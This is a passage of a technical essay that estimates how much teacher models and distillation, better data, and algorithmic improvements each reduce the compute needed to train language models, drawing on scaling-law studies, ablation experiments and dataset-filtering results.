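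Whether to count the cost of training the teacher depends on whose costs the analyst is measuring. A developer who can download a finished model doesn't pay for that training, but it should be counted for the industry as a whole, or for a world in which nobody has built the teacher yet.

Epoch AI argues that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, distillation can reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities, but it doesn't make higher capabilities possible with the same compute. A teacher multiplier is therefore meaningful only for capabilities that some model already has.

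### When distillation saves compute overall

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), mostly at Apple, ran a large set of controlled experiments to find out when distillation is worth all the compute it requires. Their teachers and students had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only by matching the teacher's probabilities.

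In one set of runs, the researchers used six teachers of different sizes and varied the students' size and training data. In another, they fixed four students and varied the teachers. They measured every model by its cross-entropy, or loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. A formula fitted to the results predicts the student's loss to within about 1%:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

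The student's loss, *L* with subscript *S*, equals the teacher's loss plus a term for how imperfectly the student imitates the teacher. The middle bracket compares the teacher's loss with the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training, marked with a tilde. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets more parameters, *N*, or more training tokens, *D*. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated from the data.

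The teacher's size doesn't appear in the formula, so two teachers with the same loss produce equally good students, even if one is much larger. A better teacher can also produce a worse student, because past some point the student can no longer imitate what the teacher has learned. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It is a problem for the idea that ever-better frontier models keep improving small models of a fixed size, at least when the students learn by matching the teacher's probabilities.

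Busbridge and colleagues then worked out when distillation beats ordinary training. In a simplified form of their accounting, the full bill has three parts:

$$\text{compute} \approx \underbrace{6N_S D_S}_{\text{training the student}} + \underbrace{2N_T D_S}_{\text{running the teacher}} + \underbrace{6N_T D_T}_{\text{training the teacher}}$$

Running the teacher takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher is more than three times as large. The table applies this formula to an invented case in which a 1-billion-parameter student learns from 100 billion tokens and its 7-billion-parameter teacher was trained on 140 billion. The last column gives the researchers' general finding for each way of counting.

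| What the analyst counts | Operations in this case | Can distillation beat ordinary training? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 0.6 × 10²¹ | Yes, up to a limit |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 2.0 × 10²¹ | Yes, up to a limit |
| Training both models | 6.5 × 10²¹ | No |
| All three parts | 7.9 × 10²¹ | No |

A developer who wants one small model and has no teacher should therefore train it directly. Distillation can be worthwhile if the teacher already exists, also serves customers, or teaches many students. In the invented case, if the teacher cut each student's own training compute by a factor of three and the developer stored the teacher's probabilities for reuse, distillation would take less total compute than direct training once there were seven students.

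The largest compute saving that Busbridge and colleagues report without counting the teacher's training is a factor of three, in their conference slides. An appendix to the paper gives smaller savings of about a quarter for a student with 500 million parameters and about half for one with 10 billion. The appendix describes these figures as including the teacher's training, but that contradicts the paper's statement that ordinary training always takes less compute when the teacher's training is counted. The figures probably apply when the teacher already exists.

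The advantage also disappears once the student trains on enough tokens, which takes more compute for larger students. A student's size limits how well it can predict text, and distillation only gets it to that limit sooner than ordinary training does. Developers often overtrain small models, so this kind of distillation may do little for some of the cheapest models on the market. The abstract of *Pretraining from Scratch under a Fixed (Computation) Budget* (2024) also raises the possibility that the compute used to run a large teacher would do more good training the small model on more text.

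These results may not carry over to the capabilities that buyers care about. Most of the models in the Apple experiments scored close to chance on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because the web text they trained on contained little of the material that either one tests. Busbridge and colleagues also did not test students that learn from text written by their teacher, which is how most outside developers use a frontier model as a teacher. They expect the broad findings to hold there but say they can't be sure.

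Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, did include teacher-written text. They fine-tuned models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and measured the energy used at each stage, including the energy to run a 32-billion-parameter teacher but not to train it. They measured quality as the average fraction of the teacher's benchmark scores that the student reached.

| Student size | Energy with existing answers | Energy with new teacher answers | Quality with existing answers | Quality with new teacher answers |
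|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.0 kWh | 16.7 kWh | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 7 billion | 19.5 kWh | 28.3 kWh | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 13 billion | 34.6 kWh | 40.7 kWh | 0.99 | 0.85 |

For the smallest student, training with the teacher took about 2.4 times as much energy and slightly improved quality. For the larger students, it took more energy and gave worse results. But the baseline students also learned partly from a frontier-level teacher, whose energy use was not counted. One of the datasets that supplied the existing answers, OpenR1-Math-220k, consists of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model than the 32-billion-parameter teacher. This may explain why the baseline students did so well.

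Almost all of the compute that a teacher of that size needs goes into its training. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. R1 uses 37 billion parameters on each token, so generating those 4 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/13,000 of the training compute. A small developer can easily afford to generate the tokens if someone else has already paid to train the teacher.

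## How much progress do small training runs make without a teacher?

One way to estimate how much teachers contribute is to measure how much of the fall in training compute comes from better model designs and training methods. If these explain only a small part, better data must explain much of the rest, and some of that data comes from teachers. Several groups have measured this by training small models with old and new techniques on ordinary web text.

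### The 22,000-fold estimate

The figure these groups try to explain comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and compared how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia and from Penn Treebank, a collection consisting mostly of news articles. They then fitted a formula in which later models get more out of each parameter and each training token:

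$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{at})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{bt})^{\beta}}$$

The loss *L* depends on the number of parameters *N*, the number of training tokens *D* and the date *t* in years. The rates *a* and *b* measure yearly progress in using parameters and data, respectively. Because training compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, the two rates add, and a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(a+b). In the preferred version of this statistical model, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

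Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, because no models in their data show a gain that large. They also warn that some improvements work only in large training runs, and say they have no compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones. Teachers probably contributed little to the figure, since for most of the period developers did not routinely train on text written by other models.

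The estimated yearly rate may be too high. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that the formula treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. If developers with better methods choose to train on less data, the regression underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much progress to the passage of time. Controlled experiments put β, the exponent on data, at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated logarithmic rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so Whitfill calculates, as a first pass, that it is nine times too high. That would reduce a gain of 3× a year to about 1.13×.

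The correction is rough. Whitfill notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. The bias could also be in the opposite direction. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 93% when better methods tended to be used with less data, and as 16.5% when they tended to be used with more.

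### Reverting one improvement at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000× by experiment. This study covers only pretraining, unlike the study of running costs discussed earlier, which Gundlach also led. The researchers took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, reverted one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss on web text.

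| Improvement | What it affects | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | How training adjusts the parameters | 1.87× |
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | How stable the model's internal values are | 1.87× |
| Rotary position encoding | How the model keeps track of word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | The function applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
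| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of each adjustment changes during training | Under 1.05× |

These factors can't simply be multiplied. When the researchers reverted four of the improvements together, leaving the optimiser alone, they measured a 1.33× loss of efficiency, far less than the 3.43× expected from the separate results. An old component may work badly in a modern model because the rest of the model has changed, so testing it there can exaggerate how much its replacement achieved. The result also depends on the method of comparison, and using individual training curves instead of fitted trends gives 2.7×.

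Gundlach and colleagues didn't test mixture-of-experts designs, tokenizers (which divide text into tokens) or datasets. From other papers, they estimate that mixture-of-experts designs contribute at most about 2×. They also estimate that all the untested innovations together contribute less than 10× in small runs. The innovations they did test also contribute less than 10×. Multiplied together, the two groups contribute less than 100×, which leaves at least 220× of the original estimate unexplained.

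### Gains that grow with the training run

They then tested whether the missing gain appears in larger training runs by comparing Transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process text one token at a time and were the leading language models before the Transformer. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶.

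The gap widens because the two designs improve at different rates. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the lowest possible loss on this text, and found that the rest of the loss fell as compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives the relative amount of compute an LSTM needs:

$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{Transformer}}} \propto \left(C_{\text{Transformer}}\right)^{0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx \left(C_{\text{Transformer}}\right)^{0.39}$$

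Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore widens the gap by a factor of about 2.4. A modern Transformer had no comparable advantage over one with the four refinements reverted; their exponents were 0.093 and 0.089.

The other scale-dependent gain comes from dividing compute differently between parameters and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into a larger model. DeepMind's 2022 work on its Chinchilla model showed that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas, not new training runs, to calculate the benefit of this change. The benefit is about 1.2× at 10²⁰ operations and more than 9× at 2 × 10²³.

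They extended both trends to 2 × 10²³ operations, which they took as the compute frontier in 2025. The largest training runs used far more, but this figure is lower because their trend line includes many smaller notable models. At that scale, all the changes since the LSTM together give a gain of 21,400×. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 846×, and the new division of compute for nearly 10×. These two changes make up 91% of the gain on a log scale. Mixture-of-experts designs and other refinements account for the remaining 2.5×.

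For 2012–2023, the same method gives 6,930×, within a factor of 3.2 of Ho and colleagues' estimate. But this match depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusions extend to about 10²³. Over that range, a small error in either exponent produces a very large error in the result. The researchers also found little guidance on training large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

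A revision of the paper lowers the 2023 figure from 6,930× to 3,360×. The total is sensitive to the difference between the exponents. Changing that difference by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, gives a range of 485× to 35,860×. The low end leaves 45× of the original estimate for data and other causes, and the high end leaves nothing. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they don't measure it precisely enough to work out data's share by subtraction.

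In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) surveys published advances and reaches a similar conclusion. Josephson's team divided the advances into compute-independent ones, which already help small models, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or not at all until training runs are large. Three compute-independent advances together produced a 3.5× gain on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Josephson credits compute-dependent advances, chiefly the Transformer, with gains of 10–50× or more and with perhaps 99% of the historical total.

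The survey is weaker evidence than the LSTM experiments. The team ran its tests at one scale, so it didn't observe any gain growing with scale. It also classified some advances partly by whether they appeared only in large models, where developers may have had other reasons for using them. One of the examples, multi-query attention, saves memory when a model runs but gave no gain in training efficiency. FlashAttention, one of the three compute-independent advances, calculates the same result faster by making better use of chips.

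### What these gains mean for cheap models

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have improved 155× between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400×, doubling about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Almost all of the 155× gain comes from replacing LSTMs.

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers can't explain much of the recent fall in cost. GPT-2 was already a Transformer in 2019, as were the language models whose prices the earlier study tracked in 2024 and 2025. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers with two older designs. The series' efficiency advantage over LSTMs trained to the same loss grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about 2×. Both results are correct, but only the comparison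 with Transformers is relevant to costs since 2019.

The shift to Chinchilla's division of compute doesn't explain much of the GPT-2 example either. If nanochat's eight chips averaged half their 16-bit speed, its January run used roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, a scale at which the shift saves very little compute. The experiments therefore imply only small algorithmic gains for models like nanochat, which might suggest that data, including data from teachers, supplied most of the rest.

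There are three problems with extending that conclusion to cheap models in general.

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web text and measured its loss, or how poorly it predicted more of that text. This doesn't capture all the gains in task performance that can come from better training data. A developer who adds mathematics problems to the data may greatly improve a model's mathematics score without lowering this loss. A coauthor of the paper made a similar point in the comments under a repost of Beren Millidge's essay on data progress, writing that the group doesn't claim data must fill the gap left by its estimates, and that the relationship between loss and task performance isn't well understood.

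Many of today's cheap models are also far larger than those in the experiments. For *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens just to compare datasets. That took about 6.6 × 10²¹ operations, thousands of times more than the largest run in the LSTM comparison. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, but scores much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI calculates that this implies progress of 2–5× a year. Because OpenAI could have used its own larger models as teachers, the example doesn't show how much of that progress needed a teacher.

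At this scale, some newer designs may save a great deal of compute without a teacher. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models in which the advantage over ordinary Transformers grows with the size of the training run. The estimated gain is 7× at 10²² operations in one study and 20× at 10²⁰ in the other. These estimates differ widely, but both exceed the 2× that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. It is less clear how such gains apply to overtrained models. The LSTM comparison used about 40 training tokens per parameter, while Wang and colleagues' test model used 1,100.

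Finally, a small model can benefit indirectly from algorithms that help only in large training runs. Suppose a new design helps only in runs above 10²⁵ operations. A company uses it to train a better frontier model, and another developer trains a small student on that model's answers. The student gets some of the benefit, even though the design would not have helped in the student's own training run.

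The student's gain needs both the design and the teacher, so the credit again depends on which one the analyst removes. If new designs help large runs more than small ones, the teacher multiplier could also grow over time, because each new generation of frontier models would be further ahead of what a small developer could train directly, and students would have more to learn from it. No experiment in these papers tests whether students absorb the extra gain.

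### The case for data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that analysts should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data instead of calling everything except compute "algorithmic". Millidge sees few recent algorithmic changes with a large effect apart from RLVR and the middle stage of training, and thinks even those two depend heavily on the right data.

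The main example compares two open-weight model families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. They have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to data. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on web pages that happened to include some mathematics and code, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble benchmarks. The models also differ in how much data they were trained on, as Millidge acknowledges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality.

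Millidge compares the change to preparing a student for an exam. A model trained on material close to the test will do better on it without becoming more capable at everything, and Llama 2 probably still contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008. Part of the falling cost of a fixed benchmark score may therefore come from training more precisely for what the benchmark measures.

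Spending on data supports the argument less directly. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, at around $1 billion each, mostly from large AI developers. Experts write questions, example answers and reasoning, and engineers build copies of websites where models can practise. This spending shows that developers value the data, but not how much compute the data saves.

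It also shows why progress from better data isn't the same as progress from teachers. A mathematician's worked solution and a frontier model's solution both count as better data, but only the model's solution comes from a teacher. If experts wrote most of the valuable material, better data could explain nearly all recent progress while teachers explained very little. Millidge's essay mentions both sources without estimating their shares, and describes its own evidence as "theoretically just vibes".

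Ho and colleagues' results seem to support Millidge, but only weakly. They attribute 16.8% of the improvement between a 2012 model and GPT-3 to using data more efficiently and 2.1% to using parameters more efficiently. Their formula can't separate the effect of better text from the effect of better ways of learning from the same text. In Epoch AI's essay, one of the study's coauthors adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

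Epoch AI finds the data explanation plausible for a different reason. Its best guess is that training efficiency improves 10× a year from all sources. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate their training efficiency should differ by a factor of about a million, which seems too much to come from their modest differences in design. Capabilities also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by algorithms whose gains depend on scale.

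### Testing data and recipes separately

Millidge proposed training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same amount of compute for each. In September 2026, researchers published a larger version of that test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a fully open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to Wang and colleagues' UltraFineWeb.

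The researchers trained models at budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations and looked for the best model size for each combination. All the models used the same tokenizer and context length. Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so the researchers scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. The compute multiplier for a new dataset is the compute needed to reach a given score with the old dataset, divided by the compute needed with the new one.

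At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data gave a 12.0× gain and newer recipes gave a 3.7× gain. Their measured joint gain was only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, compared with the 44× they would give if they worked independently.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier | Range of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0× | 9–15× |
| Recipe only | 3.7× | 2.8–4.6× |
| Both, if the gains multiplied | 44× | |
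| Both, as measured | 15× | 11–20× |

Random error doesn't easily explain the shortfall, because even the low ends of the two separate ranges multiply to 26×, above the high end of the joint range. The researchers describe the effects as mostly independent because the sum of one number for the recipe and one for the data explains 88% of the variation in scores. But that analysis covers scores at a single budget, with one run per combination, and doesn't establish that savings in compute multiply.

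Because of the shortfall, data's share of the 15× gain depends on which change comes first. On a log scale, data accounts for 92% of the gain if it changes first and 52% if the recipe does. The commonly quoted ratio of 3.24 to 1 doesn't show this range. The experiment still favours Millidge's view, since data contributes at least as much as the recipe in either order.

The result is also better evidence than the guess about nanochat, which attributed 8× to data and 5× to learning algorithms. The experiment suggests a larger role for data and a smaller one for algorithms than the guess did, but its combined gain of 15× is well below the guess's 40×. The use of a different benchmark may explain some of the gap. Nanochat's contributors also spent months tuning one recipe for one target, while the experiment used recipes that other developers had designed for much larger models.

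The ranking of datasets depends on the benchmark too. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes research papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers suggest that little of this material helps with the everyday English questions in OLMES. The Pile might have beaten OpenWebText on a programming test.

Data quality may also matter less in larger runs. A small model can learn only so much, and poor text wastes some of that capacity, while a large model can take in more text of mixed quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a long training run may have to repeat many times. Wang and colleagues report that after 8 billion tokens, a model did better on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with FineWeb-Edu than with the less strictly filtered FineWeb. After 380 billion tokens, it did better with FineWeb on HellaSwag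 and two other benchmarks. Forethought cites another paper, which argues that it is best not to filter at all with enough compute.

Small runs may also understate the gains from better algorithms, for a related reason. Many changes in model design since 2019 were meant to keep very large runs stable or to reduce the computation needed for long texts, and neither benefit appears in a small run. The researchers also tuned few settings other than the learning rate, and they expect the true uncertainty about recipes to exceed their ranges.

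### Teachers inside the data filters

The researchers didn't study synthetic data or expert-written material. Most of their datasets are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and differ mainly in how their creators extracted and filtered the text. The main way a teacher could have contributed to the 12× gain is therefore by helping to choose the pages.

As with FineWeb-Edu, the filter is usually a small classifier trained on examples of good and bad text. Those examples can come from people or from models:

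| Dataset | Examples of good text | Role of other models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training data | Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | None |
| FineWeb-Edu | Web pages with high educational scores | Llama-3-70B-Instruct assigned the scores |
| DCLM | Answers from OpenHermes 2.5 and posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations | GPT-4 wrote most of OpenHermes |
| UltraFineWeb | High-scoring pages, OpenHermes, the same Reddit forum, textbooks, synthetic educational text and selected websites | Models assigned scores and wrote some of the examples |

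All three recent filters used model outputs. DCLM trained its classifier on OpenHermes, so the classifier gives higher scores to web pages that resemble GPT-4's answers. This is the easiest of the three cases to overlook, because Wang and colleagues describe the method as manual curation, and people did choose the sources. UltraFineWeb also used OpenHermes, along with the Llama scores that Hugging Face had published for FineWeb-Edu.

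*The FineWeb Datasets* gives the clearest measurement of such a filter's effect. Hugging Face's researchers trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one on FineWeb and the other on FineWeb-Edu, the filtered version. The filter raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The average across their full set of benchmarks rose by only about two points.

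This comparison measures the effect of the whole filter, not the advantage of using a model to label the pages. FineWeb had already been filtered with hand-written rules, such as removing pages where few lines end in punctuation, but not with a classifier trained on human judgements of educational value. Some of the gain would probably remain if people had scored the pages instead.

A model like Llama labels pages faster and more cheaply than people do, but a developer without one could realistically have people do the scoring at a modest cost. At one minute per page, scoring the 460,000 pages that Llama scored would take about 7,700 hours, or roughly four years for one person. Hugging Face then needed 6,000 hours of H100 time to apply the classifier to all of FineWeb, and would have needed the same with human scores.

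Human scores would lead to a different filter, however. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), people given the same instructions as Llama 3.1 70B scored pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the model did, on a scale from 0 to 5. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages, because the study deliberately used pages whose classifier scores changed most when they were rewritten in the style of Wikipedia. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also gave higher scores to the rewritten versions in all 26 subject areas examined. It had learned the teacher's preference for a certain style along with its judgement of content. The lower human scores aren't necessarily a better guide to what helps a model learn, so the disagreement doesn't show which filter would save more compute.

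Wang and colleagues offer another substitute for a teacher's judgement. They took a nearly finished model with 1 billion parameters, added a candidate dataset during the last part of its training, and checked whether its scores improved. Each test took about 110 hours of H100 time, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch. A developer could use this method to choose among textbooks, forum posts and other human writing without consulting a stronger model. Their own candidates, though, included model-written text, so the success of UltraFineWeb doesn't show how well the method works without such text.

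These details only loosely limit how much of the 12× gain came from the teacher. If human labels and examples would have worked equally well, the teacher multiplier for these datasets is 1×. It could approach 12× only if all the improvements in extraction, cleaning and deduplication since 2019 had achieved almost nothing. But in Hugging Face's experiments, each main processing step improved benchmark scores before Llama scored any pages.

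Losing access to today's frontier models would barely affect any of the three filters, because Llama 3 and GPT-4 are good enough to judge whether a page would suit a school pupil. The DCLM filter depended on a frontier model when GPT-4 was new, but anyone can now download the same scores and examples.

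## What changes when the same model is trained with and without a teacher?

The filter experiments couldn't isolate what a teacher adds. A cleaner test is to train the same model with and without a teacher, keeping everything else the same. Researchers have run such tests for pretraining on a teacher's probabilities, for pretraining on text that a model wrote, and for reasoning. In some tests, the teacher cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of ten or more. In others, it saved little compute or slowed the student's learning.

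### Matching a teacher's probabilities

Google DeepMind's Gemma Team (2024), in *Gemma 2*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens twice, once with ordinary next-token prediction and once to match the probabilities of a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The average score on three benchmarks was 60.3 without the teacher and 67.7 with it.

Both runs used the same amount of text, but the run with a teacher took more compute. Training the student takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, and running the teacher over the same text takes another 7 × 10²¹.

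The team also trained smaller students with and without a 7-billion-parameter teacher and measured their perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 17 means a model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice between 17 equally likely tokens.

| Perplexity by student size | 200 million | 400 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a teacher | 23 | 19 | 17 |
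| With a teacher | 21 | 17 | 15 |

The taught model with 400 million parameters matched the perplexity of the untaught model with 1 billion. The taught model is 2.5 times smaller, so it would be cheaper to run. The team published only whole numbers, though, and rounding alone could bring that factor down to about 1.6.

*Gemma 2* also treats the released models as confirmation. The new 2-billion-parameter model averaged 50.0 on eight benchmarks after training on 2 trillion tokens, while its predecessor averaged 44.0 after training on 3 trillion. But the team had changed the model's design too, so the gap doesn't isolate the teacher's effect.

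Developers still pretrain small models this way. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on small models from the French company Mistral, compares two possible teachers. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) is the best recent source for a comparison with no teacher. Lu and Liu trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, once without a teacher and once with each of 24 teachers. The teachers had between 0.7 and 8 billion parameters and had trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. Every run used the same text in the same order and the same random seed.

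The taught students learned from the real text and the teacher together:

$$\text{loss} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{loss on the real next token} + \alpha\,\text{gap from the teacher's probabilities}$$

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 means the real next token is not used to train the student. Lu and Liu tried six values of α for each teacher and reported the best result, but they trained the student without a teacher only once, which gives the taught students a slight advantage.

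The student trained without a teacher reached a perplexity of 12.17 on unseen pages from FineWeb-Edu. The best students trained with a teacher reached about 11.65, a 4.3% improvement. The gain was larger on other kinds of text. Across 11 collections that included computer code, court cases and biomedical questions, average perplexity fell from 15.7 to 14.3 with the best teacher. Accuracy on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks was 40.1% without a teacher and rose by less than two percentage points with one.

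To see where the gains came from, the researchers checked whether the correct next token was among the ten most likely predictions of the teacher and of the student trained without it. For about 68% of tokens, it was in both top tens, and training with the teacher made almost no difference. For 2–5% of tokens, it was only in the teacher's top ten, and training with the teacher lowered perplexity on those tokens by 30–40%. For another 2–4%, it was only in the student's top ten, and training with the teacher raised perplexity by 55–65%. Mixing in the real text limits that damage.

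So the student does pick up information it lacked. But distillation can help a little even when the teacher isn't stronger. A teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student improved the student's perplexity by 1%.

### Turning a score gap into a teacher multiplier

A gap of 7.4 benchmark points, like the one in *Gemma 2*, doesn't tell an analyst how much compute the teacher saved. Near the top of a benchmark, a few points might require ten times more compute, while lower down a modest increase might be enough. Converting the gap takes four steps:

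1. Train the student without a teacher at several compute budgets, and plot its score against compute.
2. Find the taught student's score on that curve.
3. Read off the compute at which the untaught student reaches it.
4. Divide by the compute that the taught student used.

$$\text{teacher multiplier} = \frac{C_{\text{untaught}}(\text{taught student's score})}{C_{\text{taught}}}$$

The Gemma Team published only one score for its 2-billion-parameter model trained without a teacher, which is too few to plot a curve. Lu and Liu published enough scores because they made their teachers by training the 1.7-billion-parameter design without a teacher on six different amounts of text. The table combines their results with compute calculated from the usual formula. The 50-billion-token row is the student's baseline.

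| Training tokens | Training compute (operations) | Perplexity without a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 16.8 |
| 30 billion | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 13.1 |
| 50 billion | 5.1 × 10²⁰ | 12.2 |
| 80 billion | 8.2 × 10²⁰ | 11.5 |
| 100 billion | 10.2 × 10²⁰ | 11.2 |
| 300 billion | 30.6 × 10²⁰ | 10.2 |

The best taught student's perplexity of 11.65 lies between the rows for 50 and 80 billion tokens. A straight line between those points, with both axes on a log scale, crosses 11.65 at about 72 billion tokens. The taught student used 50 billion, so the teacher multiplier is 72/50, or about 1.4×. The multiplier depends on the test, since using the average over the 11 other collections gives 1.7×.

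The 1.4× counts only the student's training. One of the best teachers had 3.8 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. Including its costs changes the result:

| What the analyst counts | With the teacher | Without it | Teacher multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 5.1 × 10²⁰ | 7.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.4× |
| Also running the teacher | 8.9 × 10²⁰ | 7.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.8× |
| Also training the teacher | 77 × 10²⁰ | 7.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.1× |

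A multiplier below 1 means the developer would have spent less by training the student directly. Here the multiplier falls below 1 once the cost of running the teacher is included, unless the developer reuses the teacher's stored probabilities for several students.

The calculation also assumes that a developer without a teacher would keep the same model size and train for longer. A larger model might reach the same performance with less compute. An untaught model with 3.8 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 11.2 after 30 billion tokens, using 6.8 × 10²⁰ operations. This was better than the taught student's perplexity, and it took less compute than the smaller untaught model would need to match the student. By the same interpolation, the larger model would have matched the student after about 25 billion tokens, which reduces the saving in training compute to about 1.1×.

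However, that larger model would cost more than twice as much to run. A developer who cares about both training and running costs could compare models trained on the same 50 billion tokens. A model trained without a teacher would need roughly 2.1 billion parameters to match the one trained with a teacher, so the teacher cuts both costs by a factor of about 1.2. An analyst who quotes a teacher multiplier should say whether the model's size was held fixed.

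Lu and Liu repeated the comparison with 300 billion tokens for both teacher and student. Perplexity improved by at most 0.9%, roughly the gain from using 1.1× the compute at that point on the curve. They tried only the lowest value of α, though strong teachers had worked best at higher values in the main experiment, so a better setting might have given a larger gain. Still, a shrinking advantage fits what Busbridge and colleagues found when students trained on enough text.

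### Pretraining on text written by a model

The measured savings are larger when the teacher writes text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their natural text came from Common Crawl, with no quality filter. Their synthetic text came from a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which rewrote web pages in clear, well-organised English, turned them into questions and answers, or wrote new textbook chapters from keywords.

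The study compared natural text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two, using students of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. It measured their loss on 14 kinds of English text from The Pile and on Wikipedia articles.

| Type of synthetic text | Used alone | Mixed with web text | Best share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer rewrites | No faster than web text | Faster | About 30% |
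| Questions and answers | No faster than web text | Faster | 50% in small runs, falling towards 30% |
| Textbook chapters | Clearly worse than web text | Faster after about 20 billion tokens, at a one-third share | Under 5% in small runs, rising with scale |

At larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5–10 times faster than web text alone. Kang and colleagues describe the data curve for a 1-billion-parameter student with the formula

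$$L(D) = E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *L* is the loss, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is a floor that more text can't lower. Solving for *D* turns two such curves into a speed-up at any chosen loss:

$$\text{speed-up at } L = \frac{D_{\text{web}}}{D_{\text{mixture}}} = \frac{\left(\dfrac{B_{\text{web}}}{L-E_{\text{web}}}\right)^{1/\beta_{\text{web}}}}{\left(\dfrac{B_{\text{mix}}}{L-E_{\text{mix}}}\right)^{1/\beta_{\text{mix}}}}$$

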